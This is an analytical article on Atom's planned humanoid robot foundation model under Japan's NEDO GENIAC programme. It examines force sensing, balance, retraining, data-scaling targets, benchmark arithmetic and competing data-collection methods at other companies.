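π0's published inputs are images, words and joint angles, without the touch and force readings that Atom plans to use. The project's official title on NEDO's list of award winners calls Atom's model a VLA "with touch". Highlanders, whose robots are to align parts in car factories, also wants its model to predict slipping, pressing and loss of posture.

Feeding force readings into the model is fairly simple, since a linear layer could convert them into vectors as π0's does with joint angles. Getting the model to use them is harder, partly because the underlying vision-language model learned from pictures and text, which contain no force readings, so it has to learn about force entirely from robot recordings. Contact also takes up little of each episode. If the bracket catches on the shelf for half a second, that accounts for 25 of 600 time steps, and ignoring the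 force sensor in the other 575 barely increases the training loss. Atom's engineers could counter this by collecting more episodes with difficult contact or by giving those moments more weight in the loss.

Timing is also a problem because a jam can build up in a few hundredths of a second, long before a model that computes a chunk every half second can react. A faster controller therefore has to soften the robot's response on contact, as compliant control did in the Maniformer team's door test, while the VLA selects between pushing on, wiggling the part and starting again.

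For simpler jobs, robots may not need force sensors while they work. Muso Action, a GENIAC company developing warehouse picking, plans to collect data with a wide range of sensors but run the finished model on only overhead and wrist cameras, according to NEDO's summaries. If that works, the extra inputs may add little to Atom's early logistics tasks and would mostly help with assembly. Hou and colleagues' finding that touch data improved fine manipulation is consistent with this.

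Atom's planned world model could complement the VLA here. *From World Action Models to Embodied Brains* criticises ordinary VLAs for producing actions without showing the outcomes considered or the level of confidence. A model that predicts consequences would let the robot compare candidate movements and reject one likely to jam the part. In its September statement, Atom says what its world model should predict but not how the robot would use the predictions.

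### Keeping a two-legged robot upright

A robot arm bolted to a table can stop in any position, but a standing humanoid falls over if its centre of mass moves beyond the area covered by its feet. Every reach shifts that centre. If a 60-kilogram robot holds a 5-kilogram tray half a metre in front of it, the combined centre of mass moves forward by 5 × 0.5 / 65 metres, or nearly 4 centimetres. The robot has to lean back or bend its legs to compensate, starting as it takes the weight.

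According to NEDO's summary, Atom will integrate its VLA with whole-body control, software that coordinates the arms, legs and trunk. Such systems commonly use one model for handling objects, which sets targets for the hands and perhaps a walking direction, and a separate controller, which works out how to move the joints to reach those targets without the robot falling.

Toyota Research Institute (2025) and Boston Dynamics removed this division on Atlas by using a single model that controlled the entire robot and treated hands and feet almost identically. Atlas walked, crouched and lifted objects during a long sequence of packing and sorting, and adjusted when researchers closed the lid of a box or slid the box across the floor. The announcement included a video but no success rate, so it shows that the approach can work but not how often.

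If one model controls both the legs and the hands, the robot can use its legs to help its hands, for instance by stepping closer to a deep shelf. A separate balance controller can override dangerous commands and lets engineers retrain the handling model without risking the robot's ability to stand. NEDO's summary does not specify which approach Atom uses.

Developers usually train balance in simulation, where a robot can learn by trial and error without damaging hardware. The physics of a rigid body on a firm floor is relatively easy to calculate, and success is easy to score by whether the robot stays upright and moves at the requested speed. A computer that runs 4,000 simulated robots at normal speed accumulates more than five months of walking in one hour. Engineers vary the robot's weight, the floor's friction and the strength of the motors between trials so that the trained controller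 can handle a real robot, which won't exactly match any of the simulations. Demonstrations are less useful for teaching balance because a remote operator can't feel the robot tipping, and the delay in the controls would often make them react too late.

Most of these conditions don't hold for handling objects. Crushed cardboard, slippery plastic bags and fingertips on thin metal are hard to simulate accurately, and each new task needs its own simulated scene and its own definition of success. But within minutes, a person can show the robot how to pack a box. The division isn't strict, since Boston Dynamics uses teleoperation in simulation. Atom also intends to use data from working sites to bring its simulations closer to real conditions.

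### Retraining after deployment

Atom plans to keep training its model after its robots leave Toyosu. According to NEDO's summary, Atom will track five measures at working sites: the success rate, how often people intervene, the share of time the robots are running, the time per work cycle and the power consumption. It will then retrain the model on data from the site and check whether the results improve.

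The intervention rate may be the most informative of these figures. Suppose a robot fills 90 of 100 trays correctly, but a worker has to intervene on 20 of those 90. The success rate is 90 per cent, yet the robot filled only 70 trays by itself. If the worker intervenes through the teleoperation controls, each intervention also records a corrective demonstration from the point where the policy failed. Pushing the bracket into the tray by hand solves the problem but produces no such recording.

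Retraining a model only on one warehouse's data can make it worse at tasks it used to perform well, so engineers normally mix in older recordings and repeat the old tests.

Aoki said the competition centres on the speed of this cycle, but the need for careful testing limits that speed. If an old version succeeds in 80 of 100 attempts and a new one in 85, the difference is smaller than its standard error of about 5.4 percentage points, so it could easily be chance. With 1,000 attempts per version, the standard error falls to 1.7 points, and a five-point gain becomes convincing. At 30 seconds an attempt, that takes one robot more than eight hours per version. Atom will have to divide its robots' time between testing and recording.

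### Improving on the operator

Imitation ties the robot to the operator's pace. If the demonstrations take 12 seconds, a policy that finds a good 8-second movement gets a worse loss for it, because no operator moved that way. Reinforcement learning scores the outcome instead. The robot tries the task repeatedly, and training makes the actions that led to higher rewards more likely. A common objective is

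*J*(θ) = E[Σₜ γᵗ *r*ₜ]

where *r*ₜ is the reward at time *t* and γ, a number slightly below 1, reduces the value of later rewards. With a reward of 1 for a bracket in the tray and γ = 0.98 per second, finishing in 12 seconds scores 0.78 and finishing in 8 scores 0.85. A robot that drops the bracket and picks it up again still earns most of the reward, so recovery improves along with speed. Engineers have to add penalties for hard knocks, since under this formula a robot that throws the bracket into the tray would do better still.

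According to NEDO's summaries, SB Intuitions, an AI developer in the SoftBank group and another GENIAC participant, is using the method because current VLAs are slow and can fail suddenly. It plans to train a value function, which estimates future reward from the robot's present state. During training, the company would use the function to identify actions that speed up the job. On the production line, a sharp drop in the estimate would signal that the robot is about to fail, so that it could stop and a remote operator could take over.

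Trial and error on real robots is slow and wears them out, so it makes sense to first train a fairly competent policy by imitation. Recordings of the improved robot can then be used for further imitation training. Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 partly on recordings from models improved by reinforcement learning, and the general model matched such specialists on demanding tasks like making espresso. Atom's entry in NEDO's summaries includes a promise of continual learning but no mention of reinforcement learning.

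### Atom's own model so far

Everything so far about Atom's model is a plan. Atom's September statement describes future work, and its November statement covers financing for training computers and production. Neither gives a test result for the model. NEDO's timetable for the project starts in October 2026, with a beta version of the VLA due in August 2027. Work on combining the different inputs and testing at customers' sites follows in fiscal 2028, and the complete model is due in September 2029.

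## How much data Atom plans to collect, and whether it is enough

According to NEDO's summary, Atom aims to have 10,000 effective hours of data, 30 robots, and a model that succeeds in 75 per cent of attempts in conditions it has trained on and 60 per cent in unfamiliar surroundings by August 2027. By September 2029 it aims for 150,000 hours, 200 robots, and success rates of 90 and 75 per cent.

The figure of 200 robots is cumulative, so it includes any that have broken down or gone to customers by then. The success rates will come from Atom's own benchmark. The company has promised to publish it, which would let outsiders judge how hard it is, but NEDO's summary does not list the tasks. A test's designer has a lot of control over the score. Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) points out that its researchers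 could easily raise or lower absolute success rates, for example by varying the starting positions less or more. They aimed for tests on which a policy would succeed about half the time.

### Robots, operators and working days

Atom would have to add 140,000 hours in the 25 months after August 2027, or 5,600 a month. That is about six times the earlier pace of roughly 910 a month (10,000 hours over the 11 months from October 2026).

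To collect 5,600 hours a month, 200 robots would each need to supply only 28 hours, but Atom will start with fewer robots. If the fleet grows steadily from 30 to 200, it will average 115, and each robot will have to supply about 49 effective hours a month, or a little over two per working day.

Recording two effective hours can take most of a shift. In the earlier example of 12-second episodes, 18-second resets and one rejection in five, an hour of work produced 19 minutes of usable recordings. At that yield, 49 effective hours take about 150 hours of robot time, or seven hours every working day, which leaves little time for tests and repairs. The whole fleet would need 17,500 operator hours a month, or about 110 people working 160 hours each, before counting rest breaks or the staff who reset shelves and check recordings. This is several times the headcount in Yokoyama's October profile,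 so the company would have to hire many more people or pay a contractor to supply them.

Longer episodes would reduce the number of operators needed. *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes teleoperated recordings that last 59 seconds on average. With one-minute episodes and the same resets and rejections, an hour of work would yield 37 minutes of usable data, and about 57 operators would be enough. *DemoFoundry* (2026), a study of computer-generated training data, uses a figure of $290 per usable hour for teleoperation, including processing. At that rate, 150,000 hours would cost $43.5 million.

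Customers' workplaces could supply some of the hours. NEDO's summary shows data from working sites feeding into the model alongside data from the collection centre, but does not specify whether both count towards the target. If they do, 35 robots working eight hours a day for 20 days a month would log the required 5,600 hours without any operators. Most of those hours would show the model doing what it can already do, so apart from the failures and the moments when a person took over, they would be worth much less for training than the same number of hours of teleoperation.

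Atom's planned totals are moderate by international standards. According to AIRoA's plan on METI's website, Physical Intelligence's π0 was trained on 10,000 hours of data, so Atom's 2027 target would match the amount used for a 2024 model. The Maniformer team's archive already holds 207,030 hours, more than Atom plans to have in 2029. The robotics company Generalist reported in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* that it had 270,000 hours in November 2025 and was adding over 10,000 a week. At that rate it would collect Atom's three-year total in 15 weeks, although much of its data comes from devices that people wear or hold, which are cheaper to use than humanoids.

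All of these datasets are tiny compared with language datasets. *Work on Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, 2026), a presentation from Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, estimates the shortfall in real-world robot data at about 100,000 years. Atom's 150,000 hours equal about 17 years of data.

### How much each extra hour helps

Researchers often describe the effect of more data with a power law:

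*F* = β · *N*⁻ᵅ

where *F* is the failure rate, *N* is the amount of data, and β and α are constants estimated from experiments. Under this rule, each doubling of the data removes the same share of the remaining failures. If α is 0.5, a doubling removes 29 per cent of them, and halving the failure rate takes four times as much data.

Atom's targets can be read in the same way. Atom aims to cut the failure rate from 25 to 10 per cent in trained conditions, and from 40 to 25 per cent in unfamiliar surroundings, by going from 10,000 to 150,000 hours of data, which is almost four doublings. That works out at 21 per cent fewer failures per doubling in trained conditions and 11 per cent fewer in unfamiliar surroundings.

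Experiments on single tasks have shown faster improvement. Xu and colleagues trained a model to fold clothes with a two-armed robot on wheels. It succeeded in 34 per cent of attempts after training on 30 hours of demonstrations and in 84 per cent after 120 hours. In *SuperSuit*, a robot stacking crates succeeded in 4 of 20 trials after 60 teleoperated demonstrations, 8 of 20 after 110, 12 of 20 after 210 and 15 of 20 after 410. The 410 demonstrations took about 31 hours to collect. In *DemoFoundry*, average success on three tasks rose from 42 per cent with 25 computer-generated demonstrations per task to 78 per cent with 100 and 86 per cent with 200.

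| | Data | Failure rate | Fewer failures per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atom's targets, trained conditions | 10,000 to 150,000 hours | 25% to 10% | 21% |
| Atom's targets, unfamiliar surroundings | 10,000 to 150,000 hours | 40% to 25% | 11% |
| Xu and colleagues, folding clothes | 30 to 120 hours | 66% to 16% | 51% |
| *DemoFoundry*, three tasks | 25 to 200 demonstrations | 58% to 14% | 37% |
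| *SuperSuit*, stacking crates | 60 to 410 demonstrations | 80% to 25% | 34% |

The comparison is rough, because each rate depends on only two points and each experiment used all its data for one task, whereas Atom will spread its hours over many. Even so, Atom's success targets don't look too high for the amount of data. If every task needed 120 hours, like folding clothes, and no skill carried over between tasks, 10,000 hours would cover 83 tasks and 150,000 would cover 1,250. A two-legged robot with five-fingered hands may well need more hours per task than a wheeled robot with grippers, but these totals leave a wide margin for that.

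More of the same data eventually stops helping. When Xu and colleagues increased their folding data from 120 to 160 hours, the success rate barely changed, going from 84 to 82 per cent. They attributed the remaining failures to situations that arise only from the robot's own mistakes.

They then tried corrective demonstrations, starting from a different version of the model that had learned ten sub-tasks and folded clothes successfully in 58 per cent of attempts. They retrained the model on an equal mix of corrections and expert demonstrations. After three rounds, the success rate had risen to 74, 82 and finally 93 per cent. The team collected more corrections for the sub-tasks that the model did badly. With *n* sub-tasks and a success rate of *s*ᵢ on sub-task *i*, that sub-task's share of the corrections was

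*w*ᵢ = 0.05 + (1 − 0.05*n*) · (1.05 − *s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ(1.05 − *s*ⱼ)

If nine sub-tasks succeed 90 per cent of the time and the tenth succeeds 50 per cent of the time, the tenth receives about 20 per cent of the corrections and the others about 9 per cent each. The guaranteed 5 per cent helps to keep the model from getting worse at sub-tasks it already does well. Atom could follow a similar rule once its robots are running, and a few hundred hours of data chosen this way could be more useful than thousands of routine hours.

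### Settings and objects

The best evidence on variety comes from *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), by a team at Tsinghua University and two Shanghai institutes. The team collected more than 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and ran over 15,000 trials on real robots. In one experiment, they recorded people pouring water and placing a computer mouse on its pad, with 120 demonstrations of each task in each of 32 settings and a different bottle or mouse in each setting. They then trained policies on 1 to 32 of these pairs of setting and object, using different fractions of the demonstrations, and tested them in eight new settings with two new objects in each.

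Performance followed a power law in the number of combinations but not in the number of demonstrations. With 8, 16 and 32 combinations, it levelled off at about 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations respectively, or about 50 per combination. In another experiment, the team collected over 6,400 demonstrations in 16 settings, and the first 800 or so produced nearly all the improvement.

To check the result, four people spent an afternoon recording two new tasks, with 50 demonstrations in each of 32 combinations. In new settings with new objects, the trained policies folded towels in 87.5 per cent of attempts and unplugged chargers in 90 per cent. Near-perfect performance looks much harder to reach. The mouse policy scored about 0.93 out of 1 with 32 combinations, and the team's formula predicts that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191, or 37 times as many. The formula is based on only six data points,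 and the team did not test the prediction.

At 12 seconds per episode, 50 demonstrations take ten minutes to record. At that rate, Atom's 10,000 hours would be enough for 60,000 combinations of setting and object, far more than it could find or build. Its tasks are harder and need more demonstrations, but Atom will probably run out of new settings and objects before it runs out of hours. The Maniformer team's 207,030 hours cover 20,253 task records, an average of only about ten hours each.

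This is a difficulty for Atom, which collects its data in one building. Staff in Toyosu can rearrange the shelves, change the lighting and bring in different boxes, which should help with the 90 per cent target for trained conditions. Success in unfamiliar surroundings depends more on how many different places the model has learned from. When the Tsinghua team already had 16 settings, adding more objects in each one made almost no difference. Customers' warehouses would add new places, so recordings from them could be more useful per hour than recordings from Toyosu.

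### Learning one task from others

The Tsinghua team trained a separate policy for each task, whereas Atom is counting on what its VLA learns from one task to help with the next. Toyota Research Institute tested whether learning carries over in this way, and did so more carefully than most. Its team trained models on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, covering more than 500 tasks of its own as well as public data, then trained them further on single tasks and compared them with models trained only on the single task. In 1,800 trials on real robots, the evaluators matched each starting scene to a reference image and did not know which model they were testing.

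The models with broad training usually did better, especially when the team changed the conditions. In simulation, they needed less than 30 per cent of the task-specific data to match a model trained from scratch. When a real robot set a breakfast table, a broadly trained model given 15 per cent of the demonstrations beat a single-task model given all of them. Without further training on a task, however, the broadly trained models did no better overall than the single-task ones and sometimes did worse. The team later found an error in how it had scaled the training data, which may have affected this result.

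If Atom's tasks transfer equally well, its early recordings would reduce the data needed to teach each later task. The institute also found that adding more tasks to the broad training steadily improved the results, most of all when data for the new task were scarce.

Generalist has tested the same idea with far more data. It trained versions of its GEN-0 model on different amounts of general data, then trained each one further on 16 sets of tasks. As the amount of general data grew, the error in predicting the next action fell according to a power law, and success on real robots rose. A model with 1 billion parameters stopped improving early, while models with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. The best results, up to 99 per cent on some tasks, needed both the full general dataset and more than 550 hours of task-specific data.

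Five months later, the company needed much less. Generalist says its GEN-1 model, trained on over 500,000 hours of general data and about one hour of robot data per task, averaged 99 per cent on tasks including folding boxes and packing phones. GEN-0 had reached 64 per cent on the same tasks, and a model without general training 19 per cent. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from data, because Generalist also used more computing power, better algorithms and reinforcement learning. Still, Generalist, a competitor of Atom, reached 99 per cent on some tasks in April 2026, more than three years before Atom's deadline for 90 per cent.

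It is unclear how well a developer can predict a robot's success from recordings alone. *EgoScale* (2026) trained models on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of first-person recordings of people. Each doubling of the data reduced prediction error by the same amount, and robot performance improved as the error fell. The researchers saw no sign of diminishing returns, but each extra hour helped less, since going from 10,000 to 20,000 hours reduced error only as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. The Tsinghua team, however, found that prediction error often failed to match performance on real robots, so Atom would be unwise to substitute it for trials.

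There is also little evidence on how much a robot improves once it is at work. *Teach and Grow* (2026), a review of scaling research, notes that existing scaling laws mostly describe improvement before deployment, differences between training sets, or the effects of extra computation during one attempt. They do not directly cover a robot that keeps learning new tasks on the job, as Atom intends its robots to do.

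### Precision and quality

Assembly could require far more data than picking and sorting. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) examines how much data a policy needs as the permitted error, *P*, becomes smaller. In tests on inserting a peg, stacking blocks and rolling a ball, the number of demonstrations *N* closely followed

log *N* = *a* + *b* / (*P* − *c*)

where *a* and *b* are constants and *c* is a limit set by the system itself. As *P* approaches *c*, the required amount of data grows without bound. Suppose *c* is 1 millimetre and that tightening the tolerance from 5 millimetres to 3 takes ten times as much data. Tightening it again from 3 to 2 millimetres would then take another hundred times as much. No amount of data would bring the error down to 1 millimetre.

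Computer programs generated the demonstrations in these tests, so the exact numbers may not carry over to a humanoid teleoperated by people, but the general pattern probably does. If Atom's hand has too much play in its joints to fit a part, a better hand would help where more recordings would not. The company would also be better off testing tight fits early, while it can still change the robot.

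Quality can matter more than quantity in easier tasks too. Policies trained on the *AgiBot World Colosseo* (2025) dataset had a 30 per cent higher average success rate than policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, an older public collection. They still did better when trained on only a tenth as many hours of data as Open X-Embodiment contains. Some of this advantage may come from the AgiBot data matching the test robots more closely, since Open X-Embodiment combines recordings from 22 kinds of robot.

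Generalist also concluded that quality and diversity matter more than volume, but its published evidence for this is thin. It compared models trained on eight different datasets. Their prediction errors on dexterous tasks differed by less than 5 per cent, and Generalist did not give the size of each dataset.

More hours of data cannot make up for missing information either. In the hidden-block test from *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, extra demonstrations that left out the search would still have left the robot choosing an arm by chance. Even with the search included, the robot picked up and placed the block in only 60 per cent of trials, compared with 33 per cent when the operator had stood beside the robot during demonstrations.

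### What a success rate means at work

If a robot places each part correctly 90 per cent of the time, and each placement is independent of the others, it will fill a ten-part kitting tray correctly about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰). At 75 per cent per part, it will do so less than 6 per cent of the time. To fill nine trays in ten correctly, it needs a success rate of about 99 per cent per part. A robot that notices a dropped part and tries again will do better, so these figures are only a guide. Atom's 90 per cent would be a much greater achievement if a "task" in its benchmark means a full tray rather than a single part.

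The scoring method also affects the results. The Tsinghua team gave partial credit for each step, so its water-pouring policy scored 0.92 out of 1 even though it completed the job in only 85 per cent of attempts.

A small test also leaves a lot of uncertainty. If a robot succeeds in 18 of 20 trials, its measured rate is 90 per cent, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68 to 99 per cent. With 180 successes in 200 trials, the range narrows to about 85 to 94 per cent. To measure how well a robot works in unfamiliar surroundings, Atom needs to test it in many places as well as many times. The water-pouring result was an average over eight settings, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points between them, so a customer with one warehouse could get a robot that works far worse than the average.

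Failures also take up people's time. Suppose a robot spends 30 seconds on each item, and after a failure it stands idle for two minutes while a worker finishes the job. At a 90 per cent success rate, each item takes 42 seconds on average, so the robot gets through 86 items an hour and needs 17 minutes of help. One person could look after about three robots. At 99 per cent, the same robot gets through 115 items an hour and needs just over two minutes of help, so one person could look after about 25.

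Companies that want to sell robots to factories have begun to report this kind of result. Generalist showed GEN-1 kitting car parts, one of the jobs Atom has in mind, for more than an hour without intervention. The model also folded a box in about 12 seconds, compared with 34 for earlier models. AgiBot reported that its G2 robot ran for eight hours in a factory with no errors and an output of 310 products an hour, according to CnTechPost's *Agibot G2 achieves zero errors in 8-hour continuous factory operation* (2026). Over that run, at the same pace, a robot with a 90 per cent success rate would have failed about 250 times. But AgiBot also said that one operation takes 18 to 20 seconds, which allows at most 200 operations an hour, so either each operation handles more than one product or several robots contributed to the total.

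Atom plans to measure interventions and cycle times at working sites, but NEDO's summary gives no target for either. SB Intuitions, by contrast, has committed to reaching at least half of a human worker's output.

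## Other ways of collecting data, and the sites that use them

*U-ARM* (2025), a study of low-cost robot controls, notes that teleoperation is slower and more expensive than its alternatives because it needs a person at the controls throughout. Much of the recorded time may also never be used to train a model. AIRoA has recorded 80,809 hours for its planned shared Japanese dataset, using 56 Toyota service robots at eight sites, according to *AIRoA MoMa* (Takanami, Khrapchenkov and colleagues, 2026). The team selected 75 tasks, which account for about 38,000 of those hours, and trained its model on 15,952. It did not reject all the remaining hours, since some were recorded after it had fixed its training set. Atom, too, may have to record far more than 150,000 hours to get its 150,000 effective hours.

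The other methods collect data without a real robot, so their recordings match the robot that will do the work less closely. At a panel in September, AIRoA's chief technology officer, Tatsuya Matsushima, said that recordings from the robot itself are the strongest data for teaching it a particular task. Hand-held devices are easier to use in many places, but their data match the robot less closely. As a rough guide for training a general model, Matsushima suggested several hundred thousand hours of robot data, about ten times as much hand-held data, and even more video from a human viewpoint. He added that nobody yet knows the right figures.

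### Filming people at work

The telecoms company KDDI plans to collect 3,500 hours of data for robots in shops and logistics. Part of this will be egocentric data, which is video recorded from a worker's viewpoint. According to NEDO's summaries of the GENIAC projects, shop staff will wear a camera during their normal duties. KDDI expects this to cost less than teleoperation, which needs equipment and skilled operators. Because the staff stock shelves as part of their job, nobody has to empty a shelf again for the next recording.

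Turning the video into robot movements takes several steps. In *EgoScale*, software first estimates how the camera moved, then locates 21 points on each hand. It calculates the wrist's position and orientation in the room as

*W*ₜ = *C*ₜ · *H*ₜ

where *C*ₜ is the pose of the camera in the room and *H*ₜ is the pose of the wrist relative to the camera. If the worker's head moves 10 centimetres to the right while the hand stays still, the hand shifts 10 centimetres to the left in the camera's view, and the two movements cancel out. The software then expresses the movement relative to the starting pose:

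Δ*W*ₜ = *W*₀⁻¹ · *W*ₜ

A robot can copy this relative movement even if its shoulders are lower than the worker's. For the fingers, the software searches for the joint angles of a 22-joint robot hand that best match the 21 points. People have no equivalent of the robot's joint readings, so the model receives a placeholder instead.

The video shows fingers closing on a carton but not how hard they press, and the software has to estimate where hidden fingers are. Cameras in shops will also film customers. Takanami and colleagues had the same problem with bystanders and blurred 8.6 per cent of their videos before release.

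Training on human video can still help a great deal. In *EgoScale*, increasing the human video from 1,000 to 20,000 hours raised the average task score from 0.30 to 0.71 out of 1, after further training on robot demonstrations of each task. The team also tested a different robot, the Unitree G1 humanoid with three-fingered hands. Combining human video with a little G1 data raised its success rate by more than 30 percentage points on two tasks. A separately trained controller kept the G1 upright, so the experiment did not test whether robots can learn balance from video.

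In *EgoStudy*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a more limited benefit. They kept the robot data fixed and increased the human data from 1 to 100 per cent of about 1,850 hours. On recordings from a real two-armed robot, their VLA's error in predicting wrist position fell by 20.2 per cent, but errors in wrist rotation and fingertip pose did not fall consistently. In simulated kitchen tasks, the success rate rose from 38.3 to 43.8 per cent. This rise could be due to chance, because with 240 trials at each level the standard error of the difference is about 4.5 points.

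Two differences between the studies may explain this. *EgoScale* used eleven times as much human video, and it trained on the joint angles of a robot hand, while Yuan and colleagues used fingertip poses. *EgoScale* also tried fingertip poses but got inconsistent results, because small errors in the poses often produced implausible joint angles. If fingertip poses are the reason, Atom could make better use of such video by first converting it to the joint angles of its own five-fingered hand, although it would have to repeat the conversion whenever it changed the hand.

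KDDI's 3,500 hours would be useful. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) tested models trained on up to 7,831 hours of egocentric data on four real-robot tasks. The first 1,958 hours improved performance substantially, and each increase after that improved it further. But Yuan and colleagues needed about 18,000 hours of raw video to get their 1,850 usable hours, and at that rate KDDI would need about 34,000. KDDI should get a better yield from footage it films for the purpose.

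Mixing human and robot data can also work on a small scale. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) cites an experiment in which two hours of robot data and one hour of human data gave better results than three hours of robot data alone. In another, transfer from people to robots emerged only after the model had trained on enough scenes, tasks and robot bodies. Performance then nearly doubled in settings that only the human data covered, in one case rising from 32 to 71 per cent. A company with a single new robot might therefore gain less from human video until it has a broadly trained model to start from.

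### Hand-held grippers

A universal manipulation interface (UMI) is a hand-held gripper with a camera that records manipulation without a robot. The user picks up a box with it, and software reconstructs the gripper's path from the video and motion-sensor data. If a robot has a similar gripper and a camera in the same place, the robot's view will closely resemble the recording.

The equipment is cheap. *HandUMI* (2026) prices a pair of the original devices at $742, including the cameras. The HandUMI researchers trained models to fold a towel with two robot arms, using only recordings from a hand-worn gripper. They gave this gripper the same fingertips as the robot's, because a difference in the shape of the contact surfaces or in how the jaws open can make a model trained on the recordings work less well on the robot.

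Reconstructing the path is a common weak point. The estimate drifts during long recordings and can fail when the camera faces a blank wall or moves too fast. *HiFi-UMI* (2026) describes a system that has better cameras and a shared electronic trigger and is accurate to about 3 millimetres. The paper also tests whether hand-held data can fully replace teleoperated data in the last stage of training. For each of three models, one version was trained on hand-held recordings of the tasks and another on teleoperated ones. Success rates with the hand-held data were 2.5 percentage points lower, 3.1 points higher and 0.6 points lower. The result is more impressive because only the teleoperated data came from the room where the tests took place.

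The experiment shows that hand-held data can be good enough for a two-armed robot. The best model succeeded in 85 per cent of attempts at a precise insertion task. The experiment doesn't show that a hand-held recording is as useful as a teleoperated one, because the two sets contained different numbers of demonstrations. The developers have collected over 20,000 hours of data in more than 480 scenes, a variety that would be hard to reproduce in one building in Toyosu.

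Another comparison, in *ModPack* (Citron, Zbizika and colleagues, 2026), favoured teleoperation. A wheeled robot with two arms had to move a box from a cabinet to a free shelf. About an hour of recording with each method produced 102 demonstrations by teleoperation and 221 with hand-held grippers and a head camera. The policy trained on teleoperated data succeeded in 12 of 20 trials, and the one trained on hand-held data succeeded in 6 of 20. A gap that large would occur by chance about one time in nine even if the methods were equally good.

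The successful teleoperation policy also received torque readings from the robot's arm joints. Without them, a policy that used all the same cameras succeeded in 6 of 20 trials, no more than the hand-held policy. A policy with only the head cameras succeeded in 11, so torque doesn't fully explain the difference. Atom wants its model to use force, and these results are some evidence for recording force on the robot.

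Muso Action needs that less. Its robot is an arm on a slider with at most ten joints, for picking items in warehouses and loading sorting machines. According to NEDO's summaries, people will first collect data with grippers the company designed, then programmed robots will take over, followed by robots that combine programmed and learned movements. Muso Action aims for a million episodes a year, or about 3,300 hours if each lasts 12 seconds. Collecting data with grippers records only the hand, as Takanami and colleagues note, but this matters little for an arm that doesn't walk.

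### Wearing the robot's joints

MW, a Japanese company that builds houses, is developing a robot with a human-like upper body that travels along a ceiling rail and does housework. The robot's training data will come from what MW calls wearable direct teaching. In this kind of teaching, a person typically wears a frame with joints that correspond to the robot's, and sensors record the joint angles as the person works, so a computer does not need to infer them from pictures.

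According to NEDO's summaries, MW's device cannot record a movement outside the mechanism's range, so in principle the robot can reproduce every movement in the data. This avoids a weakness of hand-held grippers, which people can easily move to places a robot's arm cannot reach. However, a frame that limits the range of movement doesn't necessarily limit strength. A person could lift a full pot along a path that the robot can follow only when empty-handed. The cameras may also record human arms where the robot's cameras will later show its own.

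MW plans to record 50,000 hours a year in 50 booths, and 150,000 hours in total, the same total as Atom. Each booth would need to record 1,000 hours a year, or four hours on each of 250 working days. At the earlier example's yield of 19 usable minutes per hour of work, four usable hours would take more than 12 hours of work a day. The target looks more achievable if the household tasks are longer or if MW counts hours before checking the recordings.

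The *EgoScale* experiments offer some evidence that careful recordings of people can replace most robot data for a task. For a second stage of training, the team recorded people wearing gloves and wrist trackers, with cameras in the same positions as the robot's. This stage used 4 hours of robot data and about 50 hours of human data, across 344 tasks. The team then taught the robot new tasks with one robot demonstration and 100 human ones. It folded a shirt in 88 per cent of trials and unscrewed bottles in 55 per cent. Models that skipped either the large body of human video or the second stage failed. The robot had a 22-joint hand, but its base and torso stayed fixed.

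### Building the workplace in software

In simulation, a person can control a robot that exists only in software. *AgentWorld* (2025) describes a system in which a virtual-reality headset tracks the user's hands, inverse kinematics moves the simulated arms, and a keyboard moves the base. The simulator has exact values for every joint angle and object position, and it can restore the scene immediately. Simulation therefore avoids the hardware costs and repeated resets that *MATE* (2026) lists among the limits of collecting data with real humanoids.

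AgentWorld lets the robot's base move when the robot is travelling but locks it in place when the robot handles objects. This makes the user's job easier, but it means a legged robot never has to shift its weight while lifting, and Atom's robot must learn to do that.

Building realistic scenes also takes a lot of work. Matsushima joked at the September panel that it would be quicker to buy real furniture and tools from IKEA than to model every piece. AIRoA therefore starts from real recordings and uses simulation to vary the positions, colours and physical properties of objects. Daisuke Okanohara, president of the AI company Preferred Networks, said that computers can already generate convincing images and video but that touch still requires real data. Genki Sano, chief technology officer of the robot maker Telexistence, was more interested in testing new models inside a world model first,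 so that only promising versions take up time on a real robot.

Developers often combine these sources, which creates new difficulties. *ACE-Ego-0* (2026) trained a model on 4,530 hours of robot and simulated data and 1,480 hours of human video. It notes that the sources differ in action format, body structure, movement timing and label quality. Its team had to convert the human video into approximate robot movements before training on all the data together.

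### What the GENIAC projects chose

Telexistence plans a "data foundry" in Japan that will reproduce shops and warehouses and run many copies of them in parallel, according to NEDO's summaries. The purpose is to break a deadlock in which companies need data to install robots but have to install robots to get data. Sano said at the panel that Telexistence prioritizes recordings of people operating real robots because it considers them the most valuable. Of the projects here, the data foundry is the most similar to Atom's, which is also called a foundry.

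| Company | Main method | Target | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atom | Teleoperation of its own humanoid | 150,000 effective hours by September 2029 | Logistics, then manufacturing |
| KDDI | Workers' egocentric video, among other data | 3,500 hours | Shops and logistics |
| MW | Wearable direct teaching | 50,000 hours a year, 150,000 in total | Housework |
| Muso Action | UMI grippers, then working robots | 1 million episodes a year | Warehouse picking and sorting |
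| Telexistence | Real robots in reproduced workplaces | No figure in its summary | Shops and logistics |
| SB Intuitions | Real robots and hand-held cameras | 10,000 hours | Packing and cable handling in factories |

The hours in the table are not equivalent. An hour from Atom's robot would include data on forces and balance, while an hour of KDDI's video would show a real shop with customers in the way.

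### Shared robots in Narashino and Shibuya

The shared data centre in Narashino belongs to a consortium called J-HRTI, whose members include the drug maker Tsumura and the trading company Yamazen. INSOL-HIGH, a Tokyo company, runs the consortium's secretariat and data system. According to Yamazen's *J-HRTI Kanto Data Factory Begins Full-Scale Operation* (2026), the site covers about 1,400 square metres and has 35 humanoids, with room for 40. Operators record movements in one area, specialists label the recordings in another, and a third area reproduces members' workplaces for tests.

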